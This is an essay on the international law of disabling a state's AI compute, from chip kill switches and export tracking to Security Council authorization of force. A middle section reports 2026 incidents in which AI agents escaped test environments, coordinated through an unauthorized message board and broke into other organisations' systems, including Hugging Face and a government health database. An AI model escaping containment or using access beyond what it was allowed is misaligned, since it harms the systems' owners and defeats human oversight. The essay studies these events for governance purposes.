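# UN Security Council authorization as a legal basis for disabling a state's AI compute

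## What does disabling a state's AI compute mean, and what would the Council's authorization add?

The UN Security Council has primary responsibility within the United Nations for international peace and security. It has fifteen member states, and its decisions can bind every UN member. It can also permit acts against a state that international law would otherwise forbid. That power matters to whether anyone could lawfully switch off, seize or destroy the hardware on which another country trains and runs its AI models. The Council faced a similar problem in Iraq, where it condemned the destruction of a nuclear reactor and later ordered the dismantling of a nuclear weapons programme.

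On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor at an Iraqi nuclear research centre. Twelve days later the Council, in Resolution 487 (1981), strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that the agency had found those safeguards to be working satisfactorily. It recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

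In April 1991 the Council ordered Iraq, by Resolution 687 (1991), to give up its nuclear weapons programme and accept the destruction or removal of what inspectors found. Marauhn (1992) counted this as part of the Council's first response to the development and stockpiling of whole categories of weapons. The case differs from Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor in more than authorization. By 1991 Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost a war, and other states had reports that it had tried to acquire material for nuclear weapons in breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The legal difference is still clear, because the inspectors acted on the Council's judgement and Israel acted on its own.

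### From a withheld update to a bomb

AI compute means the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Disabling it means making it unusable by any means. People who want to restrain AI development target chips because the largest training runs need so many of them, and because somebody has to manufacture, ship and house each one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware limits, chip registries and export rules that would stop training runs above an agreed size. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these measures are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require modified hardware. A state's options for disabling foreign compute today are therefore either very mild or very violent.

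The mildest method is for a company that designs or sells AI chips to stop supporting them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading chip vendor, told shareholders in June 2026 that advanced AI data centres need "continuing support" as well as trusted hardware and software, and that building one from smuggled parts was a dead end, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Huang was answering questions about smuggling and had an incentive to make it sound futile. A data centre that loses its updates would probably keep running at first, but become harder to repair and fall behind. Offline licensing, a stricter method that Al Ramiah and colleagues list, is still only a proposal. A chip would stop working unless its owner kept loading new licences, so a regulator could disable it by not issuing the next one.

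Another way to disable compute would be a remote command, or "kill switch". Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could build chips so that large clusters shut down, remotely or automatically, once they pass a threshold. Nvidia told Reuters that its chips have no feature allowing the company "or a remote actor" to disable them, in a statement reproduced by Mujtaba, an editor at the hardware site Wccftech. In a post opposing kill switches, Nvidia called a hardwired one "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company had a commercial interest in denying that its chips had one, because it wanted to keep its Chinese customers. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese officials had begun to question whether the chips were a security risk after Americans discussed adding back doors and kill switches.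 But a false denial would be reckless when customers can take the chips apart, so it seems reasonable to treat the switch as absent for now.

Vendors can already check roughly where a chip is. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which the data centre's operator installs, reports on the condition of the chips and times the signals between the operator's machines and Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia can use the delay to estimate a location about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation does. Nvidia's technical description calls the software read-only and rules out any change to the host machine's configuration. The software was optional at first. By December 2026 Nvidia was requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run it and was adding physical inspections (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

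The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make such checks a legal duty by requiring exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for verifying that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) lets the US Commerce Department choose the mechanism, with options including periodic on-site audits and location checks. The industry's trade association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that they could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The bill is not yet law. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding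 a group of chip measures to that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Verifying a chip's location does not disable it, but anyone who later wanted to seize or bomb the chip could use that information to find it.

Seizure requires no new technology, only people with physical access to the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues list it as a tool for regulators who discover illicit chips. A regulator can send the police to seize chips in its own country, but seizing them abroad requires either soldiers or the cooperation of the target state, where the compute is located. Supervised destruction goes further because the chips can't be returned afterwards. Either the target state or a team of outside inspectors destroys the hardware, and the inspectors count what is destroyed. The model is the supervised destruction of Iraq's weapons programmes,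 and applying it to AI chips would be new.

Bombing data centres, by contrast, has already happened. During the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the damaged sites were still offline months later (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). Amazon could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, and its customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Some of them permanently lost data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). The drones hit commercial cloud sites during a war, so the strikes set no precedent for enforcing AI rules. They do show that a few drones can put a data centre out of use for months, and that this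 harms customers uninvolved in the conflict. They also show a limit of the method, since customers who can move their work elsewhere may carry on.

### What international law forbids by default

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars every member from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. Bombing a data centre clearly falls under that ban, and the Council quoted Article 2(4) when it condemned the Osirak raid. Sending troops to carry off the chips falls under it too. Declining to supply a software update does not, because withholding a service is not a use of force.

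It is harder to say whether remote disabling is a use of force. In a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Oxford legal scholar Talita de Souza Dias found widespread agreement among states that the whole Charter applies to digital technology (de Souza Dias (2021), *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*), but that agreement does not settle which digital acts count as force. Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, considered a closely related question in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), asking whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development, chiefly by corrupting the data Chinese developers use to train their systems. They think the vast majority of cyber operations fall below the threshold of force, even ones that disrupt a system or deny its use. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges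 at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, is a difficult case for this view. Many commentators call it a use of force, but no state has formally taken that position.

A command that permanently disabled thousands of chips would be much more like Stuxnet than like data poisoning. One that only paused them temporarily might not count as a use of force. Nobody can be confident about either judgment, because states have openly carried out so few operations of this kind.

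An act short of force can still violate the ban on coercive intervention. Following the International Court of Justice, Corn and Jensen say that a violation requires coercion aimed at the target's *domaine réservé*, the matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. They argue that whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended outcome. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, that might amount to coercion. But they think a carefully designed operation could hold back Chinese AI research without breaking international law.

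That conclusion offers less support for disabling compute. Bad data can slow a project quietly, without demanding anything of the government behind it. A state that shuts down another's data centres until the other state abandons a training run is plainly trying to dictate that state's industrial and research policy, which seems clearly coercive. It is also disputed whether hacking into a system on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty even without coercion. De Souza Dias notes that some states deny that duties to respect sovereignty apply in cyberspace.

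International law allows a state to take countermeasures only if it has suffered an unlawful act. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that the state takes, without force and in proportion, to make the wrongdoer stop. Corn and Jensen conclude that in most cases a country's AI research is not a prohibited intervention against another state, so it gives other states no grounds for countermeasures. A government could train a model that frightens its neighbours without breaking any rule that would entitle them to respond, unless it had first signed a treaty limiting such training.

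### Consent, self-defence and the Council

A state can lawfully use force against another on three legal grounds. The target state can consent, for instance in a treaty that lets inspectors shut down its chips. A state can act in self-defence under Article 51 when it faces an actual or imminent armed attack, though Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that AI development would qualify. Or the Council can authorize the act under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it impose binding measures and approve the use of force. Consent and Council authorization would also answer the objection that a measure short of force is coercive intervention.

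The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A permanent member can therefore veto a proposal by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. By long practice, the Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Even with all five permanent members in favour, a resolution needs the votes of at least four elected members.

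Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Charter contains no such duty for votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto coercive measures against its own data centres.

Three more provisions determine what a successful vote is worth:

- Under Article 25, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions.
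- Under Article 2(7), the UN may not intervene in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but enforcement measures under Chapter VII are exempt from that limit.
- Under Article 103, obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement, and the chapter *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* extends this priority to obligations that the Council itself imposes.

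How much the Council's authorization would add depends on the method. Governments would gain little new permission to withhold updates and licences, because they already restrict chip sales on their own authority, as the United States does towards China. But the Council could make the cutoff compulsory. If it ordered all states to end supply and support to the target, Article 25 would bind the governments of rival vendors as well, and the target could not lawfully turn to another supplier. For a remote shutdown, authorization would largely remove the need to argue about whether the command was force, coercion or neither. Armed seizure or bombing without the target's consent, and with no armed attack to repel, could be lawful only with the Council's authorization. Before giving such authorization, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of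 the peace or an act of aggression.

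## Can an AI programme count as a threat to the peace?

The Council can debate a situation, investigate it and recommend a settlement without a finding under Article 39, but it needs one to impose sanctions or authorize force. For an AI programme, the realistic finding is a threat to the peace. Training a model is neither a breach of the peace, which generally means that fighting has broken out, nor an act of aggression, which means that one state has used armed force against another. A threat must exist when the Council votes, but the harm can still lie in the future.

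The Charter does not define a threat to the peace or set a standard of proof for finding one. The best-known judicial account of the Council's discretion is *Prosecutor v. Tadić*, decided in October 1995 by the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The Appeals Chamber rejected his argument, holding that the Council has very wide discretion under Article 39 and that a threat to the peace is a more political concept than aggression. But it also said that the Council is not above the law, because a treaty created it, and that its findings must at least stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter.

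The judges had an easy case, because a war was under way in the former Yugoslavia, and they did not have to say when a finding would be unlawful. Their method matters more for AI. To decide whether a civil war could be a threat to the peace, they looked at the Council's past practice and at what UN members had generally accepted. Under that method, each finding the Council makes confirms or widens the range of situations it can later call a threat to the peace.

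The outer limit would matter if the Council declared a country's AI programme a threat to the peace mainly to protect a competitor's commercial lead. Such a finding would violate the Charter's principles of good faith and the sovereign equality of states, but the target state would struggle to get a court to agree. The International Court of Justice said in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that it has no power of judicial review over the decisions of UN organs, and Tadić could challenge the Council's decision only because he was on trial before a tribunal it had set up. In practice, the main check on a weak finding is the vote in the Council itself.

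### From armed attack to Ebola

For most of the Cold War, a threat to the peace usually meant fighting or the prospect of it. Three later resolutions show how far the Council has moved from that meaning.

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1373. It described any act of international terrorism as a threat to international peace and security, and ordered every state to criminalise terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The orders named no country and had no end date. The threat the Council identified was still an act. Knowing how to build a bomb did not qualify as a threat, although the measures also covered people who had only raised money for an attack.

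Resolution 1540, from April 2004, is the closest precedent for AI. The Council affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security, and it required all states to pass laws against proliferation and to control the relevant materials. The finding did not depend on anyone having used such a weapon. But the threat was that the weapons would spread, above all to terrorists and traffickers, and a dangerous capability was not sufficient by itself. The permanent members all had nuclear weapons and did not declare their own arsenals a threat. The Council was also building on decades of treaties that had banned biological and chemical weapons and restricted nuclear ones.

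In September 2014, after Ebola had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa, the Council determined in Resolution 2177 that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, although no weapon or enemy was involved. It was concerned that the epidemic could cause unrest and undo the recovery of countries that had recently been at war. The Council was responding to large-scale harm that was already happening across borders. Scientists had known about the virus since 1976, but its existence alone had never prompted such a finding. The Council didn't invoke Chapter VII or compel anyone; it called on states to send help and lift travel restrictions. A finding therefore allows the Council to use coercion but doesn't require it, and governments may accept a broad idea of a threat more easily when nothing coercive follows.

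### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council discusses AI under the general agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", which requires no Article 39 finding. The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Between those meetings, Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an informal session on AI and hate speech.

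At the December 2024 meeting, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the Council that AI could threaten international peace and security. He gave the examples of cyberattacks that are more destructive and harder to trace, and repressive governments that use AI surveillance against journalists (VOA, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*). Kariuki, speaking for Britain, praised American leadership in governing AI (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Nine months later, under a new administration, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, as paraphrased by the Lexington Institute (*Kratsios On AI*). This suggests that a permanent member's position on this subject can change with an election.

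Kratsios was speaking at an open debate that South Korea organised on 24 September 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the meeting that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. He also said that the future of the most advanced AI was uncertain and that the Council should plan for a loss of human control "even if their probability is small", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). This is an argument for precaution, not a claim that a threat already exists.

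The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI's promise and its risks for international security, issued on 31 December 2025 by four Council members: Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece. They did not speak for the Council. On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, according to *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

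### The briefing of 23 September 2026

Three weeks later France, which held the Council's presidency, convened ministers to discuss the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models). It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that humans lose control of it. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. The briefers were Bengio, who by then co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models.

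The ministers had real incidents to discuss. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environments where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a library of shared code. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' live systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

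Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Bengio telling the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" that no member could contain alone. He said that independent experts had validated the evidence of the agents' behaviour, and that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a human did them. He named catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control as the main dangers, and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

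Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the executives also asked for cooperation. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Delangue wanted companies to publish full records of what their agents do. Although the agents had attacked his own company, he also warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. In Xinhua's account, none of the four asked the Council to compel a state to do anything.

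The five permanent members disagreed about whether AI needed new international rules, and about where to make them.

France made the fullest case for the Council's involvement. It argued that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to access. The Center on International Cooperation notes that this reasoning would bring AI within the Council's purview. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Barrot, speaking for France, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the world must now regulate AI. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that he asked states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and build a global mechanism for governing AI.

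The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the executives' warnings "because they are right". He wanted companies to be transparent and governments to be better prepared for AI accidents. He planned to pursue a single set of global safety standards through the G20, which Britain leads in 2027. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). That principle could support an Article 39 argument some day, but Britain has not made one.

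Kratsios, for the United States, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. He accepted international dialogue in the Council and elsewhere, but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position is hard to reconcile with an Article 39 finding, which would give the Council coercive powers over AI.

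Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said countries have the right to choose AI technologies, products and services for themselves, and criticised exclusive technology blocs. He also called for better oversight, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI risks, and a firm response to misuse by terrorists and criminals. He wanted humans to keep the final decision over military AI and the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology. China is less hostile than the United States to international governance, but nothing here suggests that it would accept coercion against a state's data centres.

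Russia objected to the Security Council as the forum. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western countries dominate the Council and would probably use it to impose a self-interested approach to AI on everyone else, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Repkin wanted the UN's new body on information security to handle AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the expert group in Geneva, which had just agreed a report by consensus, to keep handling autonomous weapons. He listed deactivating systems among the ways to keep AI under human control, but said that states choose these methods at national level, which is almost the opposite of the Council choosing for them.

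Among the elected members, Liberia took the broadest view of the Council's role. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, said that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Liberia was one of the countries hit hardest by Ebola in 2014, when the Council last dramatically widened what counts as a threat to the peace. However, a subject can be within the Council's purview without being a threat to the peace.

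The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the Council had a "special duty" to ensure that competition over new technologies does not destabilise international peace. He was concerned about AI in targeting and nuclear command, about falsehoods, and about an uncontrolled race between companies and countries. He proposed common baselines for frontier systems and a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

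Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) quotes Fu telling the same debate that China opposes "using technological advantage to violate the sovereignty of other states". He did not mention kill switches, but an American vendor remotely disabling chips in China would fit that description well.

Russia has meanwhile pursued AI governance in a forum it prefers, the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and no state has a veto. An Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft resolution on the subject by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The text leaves out military uses of AI. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

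As far as public reports show, the Council had made no Article 39 finding on AI by the start of December 2026. The Center on International Cooperation lists the undeveloped link between AI and Article 39 as one of five gaps in the Council's work, and thinks the permanent members are too divided even to create a dedicated subsidiary body or a new agenda item. It recommends that the Council clarify how AI could amount to a threat to the peace. That seems sensible, because if the Council first takes up the question during an emergency, it will also be arguing about a particular country.

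### A training run, an escaped agent and a refused inspection

Suppose states agreed on a maximum size for AI training runs, and one of them exceeded it. The best argument for finding a threat to the peace is that the parties had already judged such runs too dangerous, and that the Council can find a threat before there are casualties, as it did in Resolution 1540. If the feared harm is a permanent loss of control over AI, proof could come too late for any remedy to work.

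States have not yet agreed a treaty limit on training compute, and even if they had, a breach alone would be a weak basis for finding a threat to the peace. The best argument against such a finding is that the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. A nerve agent is made to kill, whereas a model above the limit might be harmless and a smaller one might not. States also often break treaties without threatening the peace, and in North Korea's case the Council did not act under Chapter VII until the country had tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The basis would be stronger if the training run were secret, if tests showed that the model had dangerous abilities, or if the treaty required an inspectorate to report serious breaches to the Council, as the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safeguards.

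Agents that have escaped control look more like Ebola. They can cross borders without any government intending it, and a country with weak defences may be unable to stop them. The Council found that the Ebola epidemic threatened the peace without identifying a culprit, so it wouldn't need to prove who had released the agents or why. The Center on International Cooperation is concerned that the UN's founders designed the Council for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and the Ebola precedent partly answers that concern. Attribution would still matter when the Council chose whose compute to disable.

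The difficulty is scale, because the Council based its Ebola finding on the extent of the outbreak, and the incidents of 2026 were serious intrusions that did not destabilise any country. The agents at Hugging Face came from an American company and attacked another American company, so the United States was the obvious authority to deal with them. The case for treating escaped agents as a threat to the peace would be much stronger if they had disrupted hospitals or power grids in several countries and were still running on data centres in a country whose government could not or would not shut them down. Disabling the compute would then also address the danger directly, at least if the agents had not copied themselves elsewhere.

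A state that refuses inspection might seem the weakest candidate for a threat to the peace, because refusing is not dangerous in itself. Without a treaty or an earlier Council decision, no state has a duty to let foreigners inspect its data centres. It may also have honest reasons to refuse, since its hardware and models are commercially valuable and inspectors can be spies. In the November debate, Fu defended the right of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes and warned against stretching the idea of national security. A government refusing inspectors could make the same arguments.

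The Council has treated a state's defiance as a threat to the peace. In January 1992, it urged Libya in Resolution 731 to respond to requests for cooperation over the bombing of two airliners, including the handover of suspects. In March, it determined in Resolution 748 that Libya's continued failure to respond fully, and to show that it had renounced terrorism, was a threat to international peace and security, and imposed sanctions. In 2006, the Council ordered measures over Iran's failure to meet demands about its nuclear programme, but did not expressly call the programme a threat to the peace.

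With AI, the Council could likewise ask a state to admit inspectors after a credible warning, and then treat continued refusal as evidence that the programme is dangerous. Refusal would not be proof, since Libya's case involved hundreds of deaths and a state's refusal to open a data centre might involve none.

 Even so, a refusal that follows a Council request has the closest legal precedent of the three situations.

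Disagreement among experts affects all of them, and the training run most. Nobody disputed that Ebola killed people when the Council acted on it, but informed people disagree about whether the worst outcome from advanced AI is even possible. Bengio told the Council in 2026 that the dangers were "real and imminent". Yann LeCun, who briefed it in December 2024, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Donald Trump called such claims false in September 2026, and the UN's spokesman replied that the risks were extremely real, according to Vesti.az's *ООН*.

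The Council can legally make a finding despite this disagreement, because Article 39 does not require scientific consensus and *Tadić* leaves the judgement largely to the Council. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still accept that agents broke into Hugging Face. A finding about escaped agents could therefore rest on damage that investigators had documented, while a finding about a training run would have to rest on a forecast. The UN's scientific panel could narrow the dispute by giving governments the same evidence, but the Center on International Cooperation says that the Council has no systematic way to draw on such work. Until it does, a government that wants to vote against a finding can easily cite an expert who agrees with it.

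## What could the Council order, and who would have to switch the chips off?

After a finding under Article 39, the Council can order temporary measures under Article 40 to stop a situation from getting worse. It can order measures short of armed force under Article 41, and it can use or permit force under Article 42. It does not have to take these steps in order, and one resolution can combine them. For AI compute, the choice of article also affects whom the Council can oblige to act. It might oblige the target state's government or the governments of the countries where the chipmakers are based, but for force it depends on states that volunteer.

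### Ordering a pause

Under Article 40 the Council can call on "the parties concerned" to comply with provisional measures, which must not prejudice anyone's rights or claims. It has mostly used this power to demand ceasefires and troop withdrawals. The judges in *Tadić* called such measures a "holding operation".

"Call upon" sounds like a request, and lawyers have disputed whether states must obey. The chapter *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* collects cases going back to the 1940s in which Council members treated these demands as binding. The case closest to AI dates from July 2006, when the Council invoked Article 40 to demand that Iran suspend its uranium enrichment. The Council turned a technical agency's demand into a legal duty, saying it was acting "to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency. That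 December it found that Iran had not complied and imposed sanctions, and in 2015 it released Iran from the obligation.

Under Article 40, the Council could order a state to halt a training run, leave the chips where they are and preserve the records while inspectors investigate. The article is a poor basis for going further, because destroying chips is not a provisional measure and a chip vendor's home state is not obviously a party to the situation.

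It is less clear whether the Council needs an Article 39 finding before it uses Article 40. In the Iranian case it made no express finding and referred only to "proliferation risks". According to the chapter, the Council should always make the finding first. A government that expected to lose a vote on whether AI threatens the peace might want to copy the Iranian wording, but this would let the target state argue that the order did not bind it.

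### Why the list in Article 41 is open

Article 41 allows "measures not involving the use of armed force". Its examples are breaking off diplomatic relations and interrupting economic relations, transport, post, telegraph, radio and "other means of communication". Switching off computer chips is not among them.

Article 41 of the UN Charter does not list disabling chips among the measures the Council can order. It does not list setting up a criminal court either, which was one of Duško Tadić's objections to his trial. The Appeals Chamber replied that the listed measures are only examples, and that other measures qualify if they do not involve the use of force. It also held that the Council can act through its own bodies as well as through member states, so the Council could create an inspectorate for data centres without waiting for a treaty.

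The Council used this freedom in 2006, when it demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2007, when it brought into force an agreement on a special tribunal for Lebanon that the Lebanese parliament had been unable to ratify. It could therefore bind a state that refused to ratify a limit on AI compute, or that ratified one and then withdrew. The measures could also be permanent. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* points out that Article 41, unlike Article 40, contains nothing about time, and that states have accepted permanent measures in practice. Article 41 could therefore cover permanently disabling chips, unless doing so counted as armed force.

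The reference to communications also covers the internet. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) concludes that the Council may order a complete or partial interruption of cyber communications with a state or an armed group. The manual is a non-binding statement of the law by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia brought together. In 2001, a UN monitoring body raised the possibility of cutting the internet connections of UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola.

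Cutting a data centre's outside connections would stop foreign customers from using its models and could contain AI agents that were attacking systems abroad. It would do much less to stop a training run, because the chips exchange data over a network inside the building and can keep working without the internet if the training data is already there.

### Force, and the states that volunteer for it

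Under Article 42 the Council may take "such action by air, sea, or land forces as may be necessary". It must first consider that measures under Article 41 would be inadequate or have proved so, but it does not have to try them. The drafters of the Charter expected members to make troops available to the Council under special agreements. No state has concluded one, so the Council authorizes states to use their own forces instead. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a restatement of the law by a group of experts, counts about 170 such authorizations since 1990, including renewals.

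When the Council authorizes force, it rarely uses the word "force". It says that it is acting under Chapter VII and "authorizes" states to use "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". Graham stresses that an authorization must be express, so a finding that an AI programme threatens the peace would not by itself permit anyone to attack it. The *Tallinn Manual* treats the standard phrase as covering both cyber operations and physical attacks on a state's cyber capabilities. On that reading, a resolution that used the phrase about a data centre would permit both hacking and bombing, unless it excluded one of them.

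The methods of disabling compute fit under the three articles roughly as follows.

| Method | Article | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | 40 or 41 | The target state, through the data centre's operator |
| Ending supply, repairs and updates | 41 | The home states of vendors and service firms |
| Refusing to renew a chip's licence | 41 | The state that controls the licence issuer |
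| Cutting outside data connections | 41 | States whose network operators carry the traffic |
| Temporary remote shutdown | Probably 41 | The vendor's home state |
| Permanent remote shutdown | 41 or 42, disputed | The vendor's home state, or a state able to hack the chips |
| Removal or destruction under inspection | 41, if the target state cooperates | The target state and the inspectors |
| Armed seizure or bombing | 42 | States that volunteer |

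Seizing a shipment of chips is simpler than seizing chips that are already running. When the Council tightened sanctions on North Korea in 2017, it acted under Article 41 and, according to the United Nations summary, authorized states to seize smuggling ships in their own waters. Customs officers who impound chips at a port in their own country are using ordinary police powers.

### Is permanently ruining chips a use of force?

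Suppose a remote command could permanently disable an AI chip. Nvidia denies that its chips have such a feature, but states might one day require it. The command could burn out part of the circuit, or it could erase the cryptographic keys that the chip needs to start, leaving the silicon intact but useless.

Under Rule 18 of the *Tallinn Manual* (Rule 76 in Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*), once the Council has made an Article 39 finding, it may authorize non-forceful measures, "including cyber operations". If it considers those inadequate, it may decide on forceful measures, which can also include cyber operations. A remote command to switch off the chips could therefore fall under Article 41, which covers non-forceful measures, or Article 42, which covers forceful ones. The experts treat an operation as forceful if its scale and effects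 are comparable to those of a conventional use of force.

The experts list eight factors that states are likely to consider when judging an operation: how severe, immediate, direct, invasive and measurable its effects are, whether the operation is military in character, how closely a state is involved, and whether international law generally permits acts of that type. These factors are predictions, and the experts say plainly that they are not legal criteria.

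Most of the factors suggest that ruining a large cluster would count as force. The experts think physical harm to property is enough on its own unless it is trivial. Leading AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so ruining 100,000 of them would destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment. The damage would follow at once from the command and would be easy to measure, and the experts' examples of measurable effects include the percentage of servers disabled. But a command sent by a company has little military character, and using a channel that the manufacturer built in is less invasive than breaking into a secure network.

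Graham supports the same conclusion. The *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree on how much damage is too little to count, but they largely agreed that non-trivial physical damage to property falls within the Charter's ban on force. The manual also gives an example close to the AI case, in which a state is developing nuclear weapons, has ignored the Council's demands and has withstood sanctions. The experts conclude that the Council could authorize cyber operations to disrupt the programme, and they discuss this under Article 42.

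The argument that a remote command to disable chips is a measure short of force begins with the Charter's wording. Article 41 excludes only "armed force", and Article 42 describes action by air, sea or land forces. A company that sends a command to its own product has no forces and fires no weapon, and the command would not injure anyone. Economic sanctions can do more damage than the loss of a data centre, yet Graham notes that attempts to classify economic pressure as force have never won wide support. Because *Tadić* leaves the choice of means to the Council, a court would be unlikely to overrule it for putting a remote command under Article 41.

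Erasing a chip's keys is harder to classify because it does no physical damage, but some governments have left open the possibility that such an act is force. Australia counted damage to a state's "functioning" among the relevant effects in a 2020 statement reproduced in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, an online guide from the NATO centre. Italy has not ruled out that interrupting essential services could be force even without physical damage, according to another part of the guide. A cluster that trains AI models is not an essential service like a power grid, so Italy's position might not cover it. But the owner of a chip that can never start again has lost as much as the owner of a melted one, so it would be strange if the law treated the two methods differently.

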